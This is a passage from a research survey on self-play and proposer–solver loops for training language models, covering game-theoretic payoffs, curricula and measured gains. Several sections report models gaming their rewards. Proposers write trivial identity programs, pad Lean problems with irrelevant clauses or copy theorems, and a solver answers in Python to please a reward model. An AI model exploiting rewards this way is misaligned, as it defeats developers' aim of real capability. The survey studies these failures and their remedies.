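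The coin flip is the most puzzling case. If a reward has nothing to do with the text, it is equally likely to strengthen or weaken anything the model writes, so the simplest kind of update would average out to zero. But most training recipes limit the size of each update, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that under random rewards, these limited updates mainly change how varied the model's output is. A model that already solves a problem some of the time could score higher just by becoming more consistent. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that the model has already seen test problems in its training data. Both explanations may be right, but *Exploration vs Exploitation* used training data that its researchers believe Qwen2.5-Math had not seen.

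The same doubt applies to self-play on games. Two copies of a model are about equally strong, and in Kuhn Poker the winner depends heavily on the deal, so chance plays a large part in any single result. *SPIRAL* counters that training against a random opponent also gives randomised rewards, yet it made the model collapse, and that training against Gemini produced much smaller gains than self-play. If any reward could draw out hidden ability, both opponents should have helped more.

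This is a reasonable argument but not a decisive test. Against a random opponent, the result still depends on the learner's moves, so the rewards carry some information, unlike a coin flip. A closer control, which the paper doesn't include, would keep the self-play games the same and award each win at random. The gains on OctoThinker, a Llama-family model, do show that the effect isn't limited to Qwen models.

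### More games and stronger controls

Tests on more games and model families help separate these explanations. In *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes the rules of a new zero-sum game and another turns them into code, using a template whose scoring code it can't change. A model from a different family then writes its own version from the same rules, and the researchers reject the game if the two versions ever give different results. This produced 26 new games, which together with the three from *SPIRAL* came to 336 variants.

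The training has two stages. First, the model learns from games that Qwen3-32B played against itself, including the reasoning behind each move. This is distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one, the teacher. The model plays against itself only in the second stage. The table shows averages over 13 benchmarks. The three distillation columns use the same teacher and the same amount of text.

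| Model | Before | Distilled, non-game problems | Distilled, three old games | Distilled, new collection | New collection, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from the teacher. For Qwen3-4B-Base, distillation accounts for 17.0 points and self-play for 2.4. The games also matter less than the final scores suggest. The same teacher's solutions to ordinary reasoning problems were nearly as useful as the games for three of the models, and more useful for Mistral-Nemo. However, those problems came from datasets with known answers, while the games required no human labels.

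In another control, the researchers removed the reasoning from the game records and trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the moves alone. Its score fell to 28.8, far below where it started, so learning to reply in the right format doesn't explain the gains. The reasoning text was essential, although this control also trained the model to answer without reasoning.

With hundreds of variants, the role baselines from *SPIRAL* no longer work well, because each variant comes up too rarely for its running average to be accurate. Li and colleagues instead estimate the expected result as

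b = (K·ȳ + κ·m)/(K + κ),

where ȳ is the average result of K other plays of the same game from the same side in the current batch, m is a prediction from the game's rules and size, and κ sets how much weight the prediction gets. They played each sampled variant five times and set κ to 4, which gives the other four plays and the prediction equal weight. The full method also adjusts for how favourable each position is.

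The choice of baseline offers some evidence on the spurious-reward question. With the same distilled starting models and the same games, the new method beat the old one by 0.5 to 2.2 points. If any update were enough to improve a model, a more accurate estimate of its performance should make little difference. But instability in the old method could also explain some of the gap, since the old baselines often produced their best model within the first 40 updates, before scores fell.

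The gains from self-play also varied by model family. They were 2.4 and 2.8 points on the two Qwen models but only 0.9 on Mistral-Nemo and 0.3 on GLM-4. With the old baselines, both non-Qwen models performed slightly worse after self-play than after distillation alone.

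## Is a proposer–solver loop a zero-sum game?

A proposer–solver loop would be a zero-sum game if the proposer gained exactly what the solver lost. Most designers avoid this, because a proposer that is rewarded for every failure does best by setting impossible tasks. The rewards they use instead make the training more useful, but the theorems about zero-sum self-play no longer cover it.

### Writing out the payoffs

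Suppose the solver earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so its average payoff on a task is its solve rate s. If the proposer earns 1 − s, the two payoffs add up to 1 and the game is constant-sum. If texts also have a maximum length, the game is finite, so it has a value.

The game's value is not a useful goal for the solver. If the proposer can write even one task that nobody can solve, it can keep the solver's payoff at 0, so the game's value to the solver is 0. Every solver is guaranteed at least that payoff, even one that answers at random, so an untrained solver already has zero exploitability. Self-play could therefore reach an equilibrium without the solver learning anything.

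Unsolvable tasks are easy to write. For example, "Which number am I thinking of?" has a right answer that the proposer knows but the solver can only guess. Banning such tasks would give the game a more sensible value, namely the best average result a solver can guarantee against the hardest mix of permitted tasks. But finding out whether a task is solvable can be as hard as solving it.

Designers therefore change the proposer's reward. In the loop on short programs, Zhao and colleagues give the proposer a reward of 1 − s if s lies strictly between 0 and 1, and zero otherwise. R-Zero, a 2025 system that treats the solver's most common answer as correct, uses 1 − 2|s − ½|, which peaks at s = 0.5. It also subtracts a penalty for repeated questions, which the table omits. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents both formulas together.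 The figures in brackets are the sums of the two players' payoffs.

| Task | Solver earns s | Proposer earns 1 − s | Absolute Zero's proposer | R-Zero's proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 0 (1) | 0 (1) | 0 (1) |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.5 (1) | 0.5 (1) | 1 (1.5) |
| Barely solvable | 0.125 | 0.875 (1) | 0.875 (1) | 0.25 (0.375) |
| Impossible | 0 | 1 (1) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

The minimax theorem can still apply when the players' total reward varies, because the variation may only reflect a choice of units. For example, Zhao and colleagues score a wrong answer in the right format as −0.5 instead of 0. This makes the solver's average reward 1.5s − 0.5 and changes the total, but the solver's reward still increases with s.

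A game is not zero-sum if both players can prefer the same outcome to another. Under either of the altered rewards, the proposer and solver both earn more from a moderately difficult task than from an impossible one. Changing the units cannot make these payoffs opposed, so neither the minimax theorem nor the argument that low regret leads to equilibrium applies.

Absolute Zero's reward differs from that of a constant-sum game only for impossible tasks. For all other tasks, the proposer's reward rises as the solver fails more often, so it is highest for tasks the solver can barely solve. Zhao and colleagues write that moderately difficult tasks receive the highest reward, but this does not follow from their formula if the solve rate is known exactly.

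In practice, the loop estimates s from a limited number of attempts, and this changes the proposer's incentives. If the solver's true chance of success is p and it makes n attempts, the proposer's average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The first term is the average failure rate. The second removes the cases in which every attempt fails, which would otherwise earn a reward of 1. With eight attempts per task, the proposer's expected reward is highest when each attempt has about a 26 per cent chance of success. With 64 attempts, that figure falls to about 6 per cent. Using more attempts to measure the solve rate more accurately would therefore push the proposer towards harder tasks.

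A further complication is that both roles share one network. Zhao and colleagues define the objective as the proposer's reward plus λ times the solver's reward, where λ is a constant. If the solver earned s, the proposer earned exactly 1 − s, and λ were 1, this sum would equal 1 whatever the network did, so training could not improve it. The roles behave like separate players only because training updates the network on each text using the reward for the role that produced it.

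### Language Self-Play with and without a zero-sum payoff

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests a loop in which the proposer and solver have opposed payoffs. One model plays both roles, writing instructions and then following them, and a separate reward model scores the answers. If R(q, a) is the score of answer a to instruction q, the solver is trained to maximise the average of R and the proposer is trained to minimise it. The researchers call this version LSP-Zero, where "Zero" stands for zero-sum.

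A proposer could win this game by writing gibberish. To discourage that, the training penalises both roles for moving too far from the original model. Some runs still degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". In one common pattern, the solver answered most instructions in Python, whether or not that helped, because the learned reward model scored such answers highly. In that case, the solver was exploiting the reward model, rather than the proposer exploiting the solver.

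The researchers then added a quality score to both players' rewards. A copy of the original model rates each exchange from 0 to 7, giving points for a clear instruction and for a useful, well-written answer. If V is the average reward for the answers to an instruction and Q is their average quality score, the solver earns V + Q and the proposer earns −V + Q. The total is 2Q, so both players are now rewarded for sensible exchanges. Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that the game is no longer zero-sum, and report that with this score training could continue "effectively, indefinitely".

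The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o judged better than those of the original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions. The original model would win about a third of the time against itself, because a third of the comparisons are ties.

| Starting model | Before self-play | LSP-Zero | With the quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | About 33 | 40.1 | 40.6 |
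| The same model after reinforcement learning on the Alpaca dataset | 40.9 | 40.0 | 43.1 |

The zero-sum version did almost as well as the version with the quality score when training started from the original model. When training started from the better-trained model, the zero-sum version made results slightly worse, while the other improved them. The differences are mostly small, but they don't suggest that the method works because the payoffs are opposed.

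The first abstract of *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* describes self-play as more effective than training on data. The first row doesn't support this, since ordinary reinforcement learning on Alpaca reached 40.9. The conference version's abstract drops the comparison and states only that self-play alone can improve models.

In the examples that Kuba and colleagues print, the proposer's instructions become harder to fulfil as training proceeds. After 500 updates, it generated a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it generated a request for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank, and after 1,500, a request for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. The solver's responses described both of the later requests as extremely challenging, if not impossible, but still sketched an answer.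 Three examples can't establish a trend, but rewarding the proposer when the solver fails does push in this direction.

### A curriculum instead of an opponent

It may be better to think of the proposer as a teacher than as an opponent. In curriculum learning, a model trains on tasks chosen to suit its current ability, usually easy ones first. An automatic curriculum adjusts the tasks as the model improves.

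Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) write in *Position*, the slides for a talk at the ICML conference, that proposer–solver loops are not zero-sum, have no Nash equilibrium and are "more like autonomous Curriculum Learning". The heading is "Not Real Self-Play". The claim about equilibrium is too strong, because John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one. However, the loops lack a value that each side can guarantee itself, and there is no proof that self-play will find a good equilibrium.

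Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who built the first superhuman programs for no-limit poker, raised a different objection in a 2025 interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He said the guarantee suits chess, Go and two-player poker, where developers want an unbeatable strategy. He imagined one model posing difficult maths questions and another solving them, "like a two-player zero-sum game". The first model could ask for 30-digit multiplications, which were hard for language models, but he doubted that learning to do them would be progress in a direction anyone wanted.

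Liu and colleagues deny that the loops are zero-sum, whereas Brown's example shows that a zero-sum loop could have the wrong goal. Brown's objection also applies to the altered rewards. A computer can check multiplication without error, and a model that gets some but not all problems right has a solve rate between 0 and 1, so Absolute Zero's and R-Zero's formulas would both reward such tasks.

One reply to both objections is that a curriculum can be useful without an equilibrium. The loop is meant to make the solver better at problems outside the loop, which no theorem about games guarantees anyway. The proposer only has to supply tasks the solver can learn from.

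A middling solve rate helps the solver learn because many algorithms for training language models compare each attempt at a task with the average of the other attempts. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, none is better than average and the solver learns nothing from the task. At a solve rate of s, the variance of the scores is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at one half, 0.11 at one in eight, and zero at either extreme. SPICE, a loop that draws its questions from documents, rewards the proposer most when this variance is 0.25.

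Such loops can also be analysed without opponents. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) represents theorems as points in a network, with links between related ones. One kind of proposer it considers moves at random from a theorem to one of its neighbours. This proposer has no payoff, so questions about equilibrium don't arise, and the analysis depends instead on how the theorems are connected.

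In a zero-sum game, exploitability measures how far a strategy is from equilibrium. A curriculum designed to keep the solve rate near one half has no such measure of progress. The solve rate stays near one half whether the solver improves quickly or not at all, so detecting improvement requires tests outside the loop.

Difficulty is also a poor measure of what a task teaches. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), the paper behind the talk, Liu, Qi and colleagues point out that a task can be hard merely because it requires a long search. A curriculum may keep getting harder while repeating the same kind of problem. They regard difficulty as useful only if it exposes new structure that the solver can learn, and their experiments try to measure this directly.

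### How proposers exploit a reward for difficulty

A proposer can collect rewards for worthless tasks, such as trivial ones, even when the verifier makes no mistakes. According to Liu and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues reported that the proposer in the loop on programs tended towards problems built on f(x) = x, which returns its input unchanged.

The proposer's habit of writing trivial programs may come from how Zhao and colleagues score proposals. A task that the solver always gets right earns the proposer nothing, but a badly formatted proposal scores −1, and a program that fails Python's checks counts as badly formatted. A trivial program that runs is therefore safer than an ambitious one that might not. Confirming this explanation would take an experiment with a different penalty.

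Needlessly complicated tasks are the opposite problem. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, studied them in Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. They started with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write Lean proofs, and a fixed list of 3,323 target problems. In each round, the proposer wrote an easier, related problem for each target that the solver hadn't yet proved. The solver then made eight attempts at each target and each new problem.

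In the simplest version of this loop, the proposer received a reward of 1 − s, or nothing if every attempt failed or the problem was among the easiest 30 per cent of its batch. The proposer learned to score very well on this reward. After about four million attempts, it began to produce far more problems of suitable difficulty, but this didn't lead the solver to prove more of the targets.

The proposer's new problems had become long chains of alternatives. Fewer than 10 per cent of the original targets have the form "A or B", but the share among the proposer's problems rose to over 80 per cent. The proposer's statements also grew to nearly ten times the length of the target statements. A statement such as "A or B or C" is true if any part is true, so a proposer can add irrelevant clauses to a provable statement without making it unprovable. The solver then has to work out which part to prove.

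The proposer did even worse when it couldn't see the targets. It still wrote problems that the solver found hard, but the solver proved no more targets than with ordinary reinforcement learning without a proposer. In both cases, Lean had checked the proofs and the solve rates were in the intended range, so the mistake was to assume that hard problems would be useful ones.

A solver can also leave the proposer with nothing to learn from. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a common type of algorithm that compares attempts within a group, the solver's answers quickly lost variety. It then solved most problems either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped improving, and the loop did no better than reinforcement learning alone.

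### Judging the tasks as well as the answers

To remedy this, Bailey and colleagues add a third role, the Guide, which scores each new problem for its relevance to the target and its clarity. The proposer's reward is the difficulty reward multiplied by this score, so the proposer gets little for a convoluted problem, however hard it is. The Guide is a copy of the starting model that doesn't change during training.

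With the Guide, the proposer's problems kept about the same length and form as the targets. The effect on the solver was smaller. Fitted curves level off at 67.1 per cent of targets solved with the Guide and 65.5 per cent without it, and Bailey and colleagues advise caution with differences below 1.1 points. Both versions did much better than reinforcement learning alone, so most of the benefit came from having a proposer that could see the targets, even though the proposer without the Guide eventually went wrong.

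They also tried the simpler remedy of keeping the proposer fixed, as DeepMind did in its theorem-proving system AlphaProof. A fixed proposer can't learn to exploit its reward, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem it wrote, which left fewer useful ones to train on. The solver did better than with no proposer, but worse than with a trained proposer and no Guide.

With the full method, the 7-billion-parameter model proved more of the targets than a related model with 671 billion parameters, but the comparison favours the smaller model. The larger model had four attempts at each target, while the smaller one had trained on the targets for 200 rounds and made about 1,900 attempts per target, including its attempts at the proposer's problems. A stronger result is that the full method solved almost 10 per cent of the 1,346 targets that reinforcement learning alone never solved, although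 it also made twice as many attempts.

The Guide still depended on human judgement. Bailey and colleagues read the problems from a long trial run, identified their flaws and instructed the Guide to mark down problems with those flaws. If a later proposer produced problems that were unhelpful in a new way, someone might have to notice and update the instructions. Bailey and colleagues suggest training the Guide as well, for example by rewarding it for problems that soon lead to a proof of the target.

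Human examples are another way to guide a proposer. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline of proposer–solver loops to models reinforcing their own errors and asking less varied questions. Their system, R-Few, shows the proposer up to five examples from a small human-labelled collection before it writes a question. Trained with R-Few using 5 per cent of a 232,000-question dataset, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 56.7 per cent on nine benchmarks, compared with 53.7 per cent with R-Zero. The solver also trained on the human examples, so the gain can't be attributed to the proposer alone.

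### Rewarding a task for where it moves the solver

*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces difficulty with an estimate of how much a task would teach. Training a neural network involves calculating a gradient, which shows how its error on a text would change if each of its weights changed slightly. If the gradients for two tasks point in similar directions, a small training step on one should reduce the error on the other. The method therefore compares a proposed task with reference problems that represent what the developers want the solver to learn. The proposer earns

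cos(g, r) = ⟨g, r⟩ / (‖g‖·‖r‖),

where g is the gradient for the proposed task and r is the gradient for the reference problems. The reward is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Dividing by their lengths stops the proposer from raising its reward merely by writing tasks with large gradients. A task earns this reward only if the solver gets it right in some attempts but not all.

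This reward moves the loop even further from a zero-sum game, because the proposer gains when its tasks help the solver rather than when the solver fails.

The researchers tested it in the loop on programs, using Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The proposer never saw the reference, a set of 32 maths problems with solutions. The table gives average accuracy over the last quarter of training. In the second row, only the solver's answers earned rewards, but the proposer still changed because it shared the solver's network.

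| Proposer's reward | Three coding tests | Five maths tests | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6 | 40.5 | – |
| None | 55.0 | 48.0 | 70 |
| Difficulty, as in Absolute Zero | 56.9 | 47.7 | 71 |
| Gradient comparison | 58.4 | 50.4 | 95 |

The row without a proposer reward is the most surprising. It comes from a single run, but it suggests that rewarding the proposer for difficulty added about two points in coding and nothing in maths. Most of the improvement came from training the solver on whatever tasks the model wrote.

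The gradient reward did better on both sets of tests but used a third more computing time. At 69 GPU-hours each, it led the difficulty reward by about 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in maths, and at 40 GPU-hours it was behind on both. The maths average also varied by about 2.9 points between its three runs. The gradient reward also had the advantage of the 32 solved problems, which the difficulty reward didn't have.

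In Lean, the proposer exploited the new reward by copying theorems it was shown. The researchers used the same 3,323 targets as Bailey and colleagues, but showed the proposer a theorem that the solver had already proved and used that proof as the reference. Copying the theorem was the easiest way to match the reference gradient. By round 75, near-copies made up 96 per cent of the eligible problems, and many changed only the names. Under the difficulty reward, the share of near-copies had fallen below 1 per cent by round 40.

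The researchers then multiplied the reward by 1 − J, where J is the share of words and symbols that the new problem and the original theorem have in common. An exact copy received no reward, and copying fell below 0.5 per cent. With this correction, the loop took 2,787 GPU-hours to prove as many targets as it did in 4,652 with the difficulty reward, a 40 per cent reduction. After 150 rounds, however, it had proved 2,031 targets with the correction and 2,010 with the difficulty reward, and the researchers ran each method only once. A reward for novelty alone did worse than the difficulty reward.

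### Minimax regret

These remedies make the proposer a better teacher but do not restore the guarantee. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues tried to restore it with PAIRED, a method they introduced in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). PAIRED was developed for agents that learn in simulated environments such as mazes, but the same payoffs make sense for written tasks.

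PAIRED trains two solvers, a protagonist and an antagonist. The proposer and the antagonist each receive the antagonist's result minus the protagonist's, and the protagonist receives the negative of that difference. The difference estimates the protagonist's regret, which here means how much better another solver could have done on the task, not a comparison over many rounds of play.

| Task | Antagonist's solve rate | Protagonist's solve rate | Proposer earns |
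|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable, but the protagonist is behind | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Both solvers succeed half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The proposer gets no reward for an impossible task, because both solvers fail it. It is rewarded only for a task that the antagonist can do and the protagonist can't, so each reward is evidence that the task is solvable.

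There are three learners, but the proposer and the antagonist have identical payoffs and can count as one team. The team gains exactly what the protagonist loses, so the game between them is zero-sum. If the numbers of tasks and strategies are finite, the minimax theorem applies. The protagonist's equilibrium strategy is the π that minimises

max over x and ρ of [s(ρ, x) − s(π, x)],

where s(π, x) is the solve rate of strategy π on task x and ρ is any rival strategy. In other words, it keeps the largest shortfall against any rival on any task as small as possible. If some strategy could solve every solvable task, the smallest possible shortfall would be zero, and the protagonist in equilibrium would solve every solvable task too.

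When no strategy does best on every task, the protagonist has to compromise. Suppose only two solvers are possible. The first solves an easy task every time and a hard task 20 per cent of the time, the second solves them 80 and 60 per cent of the time, and neither can solve an impossible task. Both have a worst solve rate of zero, but they differ in regret, which is how far a solver falls short of the better one on the same task. The first solver's regret reaches 40 points, on the hard task, and the second's reaches 20, on the easy task. The equilibrium strategy uses the first solver a third of the time and the second otherwise, which reduces the largest expected regret to about 13 points.

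The guarantee assumes that the proposer and the antagonist make the best choice as a team, not just separately. Suppose the antagonist is slightly better than the protagonist at algebra and could learn to be far better at geometry. The antagonist has no reason to learn geometry if the proposer sets only algebra, and the proposer has no reason to set geometry if the antagonist can't do it. Neither gains by changing alone, so all three learners can be in equilibrium while the protagonist remains weak at geometry.

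The guarantee also assumes that training reaches the equilibrium. It covers only strategies that the antagonist could adopt and tasks that the proposer could write. If neither solver has learned to do a task, the proposer earns nothing for it, even if a better solver could do it easily. The verifier must also be right, because a wrongly marked answer can create a false gap between the solvers' scores.

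Even if all these assumptions hold, minimising regret may not produce the best curriculum. When both solvers succeed half the time, the proposer earns no reward, although such tasks would give each solver the most varied results to learn from. Rewarding the proposer for regret doesn't resolve Brown's objection either. If the antagonist became good at 30-digit multiplication before the protagonist did, the proposer would earn more by setting multiplication problems than by setting any problem that both solved equally often.

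## How far do proposer–solver loops without external data improve, and why do they stall?

Models trained on their own tasks usually score higher on outside tests, by about 3 to 16 points in the studies below. Much of the gain comes early, and several groups report that it then levels off or reverses. This can happen even if the verifier never makes a mistake, because the solver also needs a steady supply of tasks it can still learn from.

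### What "zero data" leaves out

Like Absolute Zero, the other well-known "zero data" loops start from language models pretrained on human text. The label means only that people supply no questions or answers for this stage of training.

Absolute Zero starts with a model, a Python interpreter, written instructions for each kind of task and one example program, which returns its input unchanged. Zhao and colleagues note that the model could have started without the example. The model first writes a stock of programs. During training, each time it proposes a new program, it sees a few past ones and an instruction to write something different.

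*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of one pretrained model separately, one as proposer and one as solver, and counts the solver's most common answer to each question as correct.

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) starts with models already trained to follow instructions. A single prompt names a topic, such as three-digit arithmetic or algebra word problems. For these two topics, the most common answer again counts as correct. For programming, the proposer also writes five unit tests, which run the solver's program on chosen inputs, and the solver's reward is the fraction of tests the program passes.

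| System | Starting model | Tasks | What counts as right | Reported gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Short programs | The result of running Python | 10.2, averaged over coding and maths |
| R-Zero | Qwen3-4B-Base | Reasoning questions | The most common answer | 6.5 in maths, 7.5 in general reasoning |
| Self-Questioning | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Arithmetic | The most common answer | 15.7 in multiplication |
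| Self-Questioning | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Algebra | The most common answer | 16.0 in linear equations |
| Self-Questioning | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct | Programming | The proposer's own unit tests | 7.1 in programming contests |

The rows aren't directly comparable because Chen and colleagues tested their models on the topics named in the prompts, whereas Absolute Zero's maths tests are very different from its training tasks.

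### How much of the gain is new ability?

Absolute Zero's best 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.4, 1.8 points more than its closest rival in the comparison, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained on 57,000 human-curated maths problems. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from plain Qwen2.5-7B, while Absolute Zero's best model started from the coding variant. Starting from the plain model, Absolute Zero reached only about 46.8, behind Open-Reasoner-Zero and level with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the developer's instruction-tuned version, at 46.7. Matching that version without human questions is impressive, but it doesn't show that the loop improves a model more than ordinary training would.

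Zhao and colleagues also report that larger models gain more. The table gives average scores before and after training.

| Starting model | Coding | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

Among the Qwen models, the trend holds for maths but not for coding, where the 7B model gained most. The 14B model also started with a lower maths score than the 7B model, which suggests that the test was missing some of its mathematical ability. As with the base models in *SPIRAL*, some of its 22.8-point gain may come from learning how to present an answer. Llama gained much less from the loop. Its overall gain was 3.2 points, slightly less than the 4.5 it gained from ordinary reinforcement learning on human-curated maths problems.

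Chen and colleagues ran a control that rewarded only the format of the answer. This raised the score on linear equations from 44.0 to 55.3 per cent, compared with 60.0 for the full method, so about 70 per cent of the gain did not require judging whether answers were right. In multiplication, the control raised the score only from 79.1 to 82.6 per cent, while the full method reached 94.8. The loop clearly improved the model's multiplication, but multiplication is close to the skill that Brown doubted was worth training.

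A single benchmark can also distort the average gain. When Yu and colleagues reran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base, its average over nine tests rose from 41.9 to 48.2. Nearly a third of that gain came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, where its score rose from 72.6 to 90.6. Qwen3-8B-Base already scored 90.9 on GSM8K before training, and its average rose by only 3.8 points. Without GSM8K, the smaller model gained 4.9 points and the larger one 4.1, which reduces the difference between their gains from 2.5 points to 0.8.

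### Where the curves flatten

On tests that resemble Absolute Zero's own tasks, the 7B and 14B models were still improving after 200 updates, while the 3B model appeared to have levelled off. At 384 texts per update, 200 updates cover only about 77,000 texts, whereas AlphaGo Zero played millions of games. The larger models' progress is therefore weak evidence of how long a loop can keep improving.

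According to Liu and colleagues, R-Zero's developers saw its performance peak early and then fall, and Dr. Zero's developers saw the same in a later loop for models that use a search engine. Yu and colleagues write that Absolute Zero and R-Zero often plateau quickly and may get worse with more training. The decline is hard to interpret because R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as correct, and that answer can be wrong. Absolute Zero's plateau is better evidence that a loop can stall even with a sound verifier, since Python determines what each program returns.

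*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence in the other direction. The proposer starts with an answer from a fixed list, such as the name "Dr. Will Boyd". It uses a search engine to find facts about that person and writes a question to which the name is the answer. The solver first tries the question using the proposer's search results, mixed with some irrelevant documents. If it succeeds, the question enters training, and the solver has to answer it again by doing its own searches.

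For accepted questions, the proposer receives a reward of 1 − s, where s is the solve rate, so the two roles have opposed payoffs. The usual problem with this reward is that the proposer can win by asking unanswerable questions, which the check against the search results prevents. Lu and colleagues report that the two roles improved together and that training raised performance on all their benchmarks, whether or not the model had already been trained to search.

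Search Self-play is good evidence that opposed payoffs don't have to ruin a proposer–solver loop if something screens out impossible tasks. It is weaker evidence that closed loops can avoid stalling, because it isn't a closed loop itself. It takes its answers from a list and its facts from documents that the model didn't write.

### Why a correct verifier is not enough

A proposer can only write questions that its network makes reasonably likely. Since the model's underlying knowledge doesn't change, those questions become increasingly familiar. Yu and colleagues call this diversity collapse.

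*R-Diverse* (2026) describes tasks that look varied but exercise the same skills, a problem that counting different-looking questions may not reveal. For example, questions about two taps filling a bath, two painters finishing a fence and two printers sharing a job can all require the same equation. A penalty for repeated wording would let all three through, and a solver that had mastered one would learn little from the others.

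The proposer may also fall behind the solver. Reinforcement learning makes the solver better at the proposer's tasks, but Liu and colleagues point out that nothing ensures the proposer improves to match, even when the two roles share a network. The solver can then run out of useful tasks, as happened when Bailey and colleagues tested a fixed proposer.

Limits on the solver can have the same effect. A network of fixed size may run out of capacity to learn new patterns. A limit on answer length can cut off the solver's reasoning on harder tasks, so that it fails on tasks it has the skills to solve.

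A more basic objection is that a closed loop can't create information, since everything it produces comes from the weights it started with. Liu and colleagues accept this for information in Shannon's sense, which measures uncertainty and ignores how much computation a learner needs. But a learner with limited computing power can still benefit from working things out. For example, a proposer could choose two large prime numbers, multiply them and ask the solver to recover them from the product, which is much harder than multiplying. The proposer would know the answer without being able to solve the problem itself.

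Absolute Zero's tasks of finding an input that produces a given output can work this way, but the difference in difficulty has to suit the solver. If recovering the input is far beyond the solver's ability, the right answers look random to it and it learns nothing.

### Measuring how much is left to learn

Liu and colleagues argue that a loop can keep improving only if each round of data contains more structure for the model to learn. They measure this with epiplexity, a quantity from recent work by Finzi and colleagues. Suppose you want to send someone a dataset X by first sending a model P that predicts it, then sending corrections wherever the model is wrong. The expected total length in bits is

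|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))],

where |P| is the length of the model's description and the second term is the length of the corrections. Among all models within a given limit on size and computing time, let P* be the one that makes the total shortest. The epiplexity of the data is |P*|, and the corrections that remain are what still looks random to a learner with those limits.

A file of zeros has low epiplexity because a tiny model predicts it perfectly. A record of coin flips also has low epiplexity, because no model can predict the flips better than chance. Epiplexity is high only for data with complicated patterns that the learner can find.

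Since |P*| can't be read off a neural network, Liu and colleagues train a model on the data and estimate it as

Σᵢ [log₂(1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ)) − log₂(1/P_M(Zᵢ))],

where Zᵢ is the i-th token, Pᵢ is the model just before it first sees that token, and P_M is the fully trained model. If 1,000 tokens cost 3 bits each at first sight and 1 bit each after training, the estimate is 2,000 bits. It is zero if training makes no difference, whether the tokens were easy all along or stayed unpredictable.

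Liu and colleagues first compared fixed sets of Absolute Zero tasks written by different models. More capable proposers wrote tasks with higher epiplexity, and tasks that required finding a program scored much higher than the other two kinds. Across Qwen2.5 learners from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, epiplexity rose with model size and then fell. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to larger models memorising the data instead of finding patterns.

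They then ran Absolute Zero's training on Qwen2.5-3B for nine iterations. The table shows the solver's average reward and the epiplexity, in thousands of bits, for each kind of task.

| Iteration | Find the program: reward | Epiplexity | Find the input: reward | Epiplexity | Predict the output: reward | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.30 | 75.7 | 0.15 | 48.8 | −0.04 | 146.2 |
| 2 | −0.28 | 76.7 | 0.57 | 49.4 | 0.27 | 156.3 |
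| 3 | −0.27 | 458.9 | 0.73 | 49.2 | 0.24 | 148.9 |
| 4 | −0.23 | 459.6 | 0.78 | 162.5 | 0.22 | 157.4 |
| 5 | −0.16 | 76.5 | 0.85 | 50.2 | 0.27 | 45.4 |
| 6 | −0.20 | 76.7 | 0.90 | 177.6 | 0.22 | 45.2 |
| 7 | −0.19 | 462.1 | 0.88 | 181.3 | 0.33 | 151.7 |
| 8 | −0.19 | 77.2 | 0.91 | 183.3 | 0.39 | 151.8 |
| 9 | −0.15 | 474.3 | 0.94 | 49.2 | 0.32 | 160.0 |

The solver's rewards rose overall, but epiplexity fluctuated. Liu and colleagues conclude that we can't tell from rewards alone whether a loop is still producing anything worth learning. They also report that the solver's ability declined during self-play and that the proposer's problems became repetitive.

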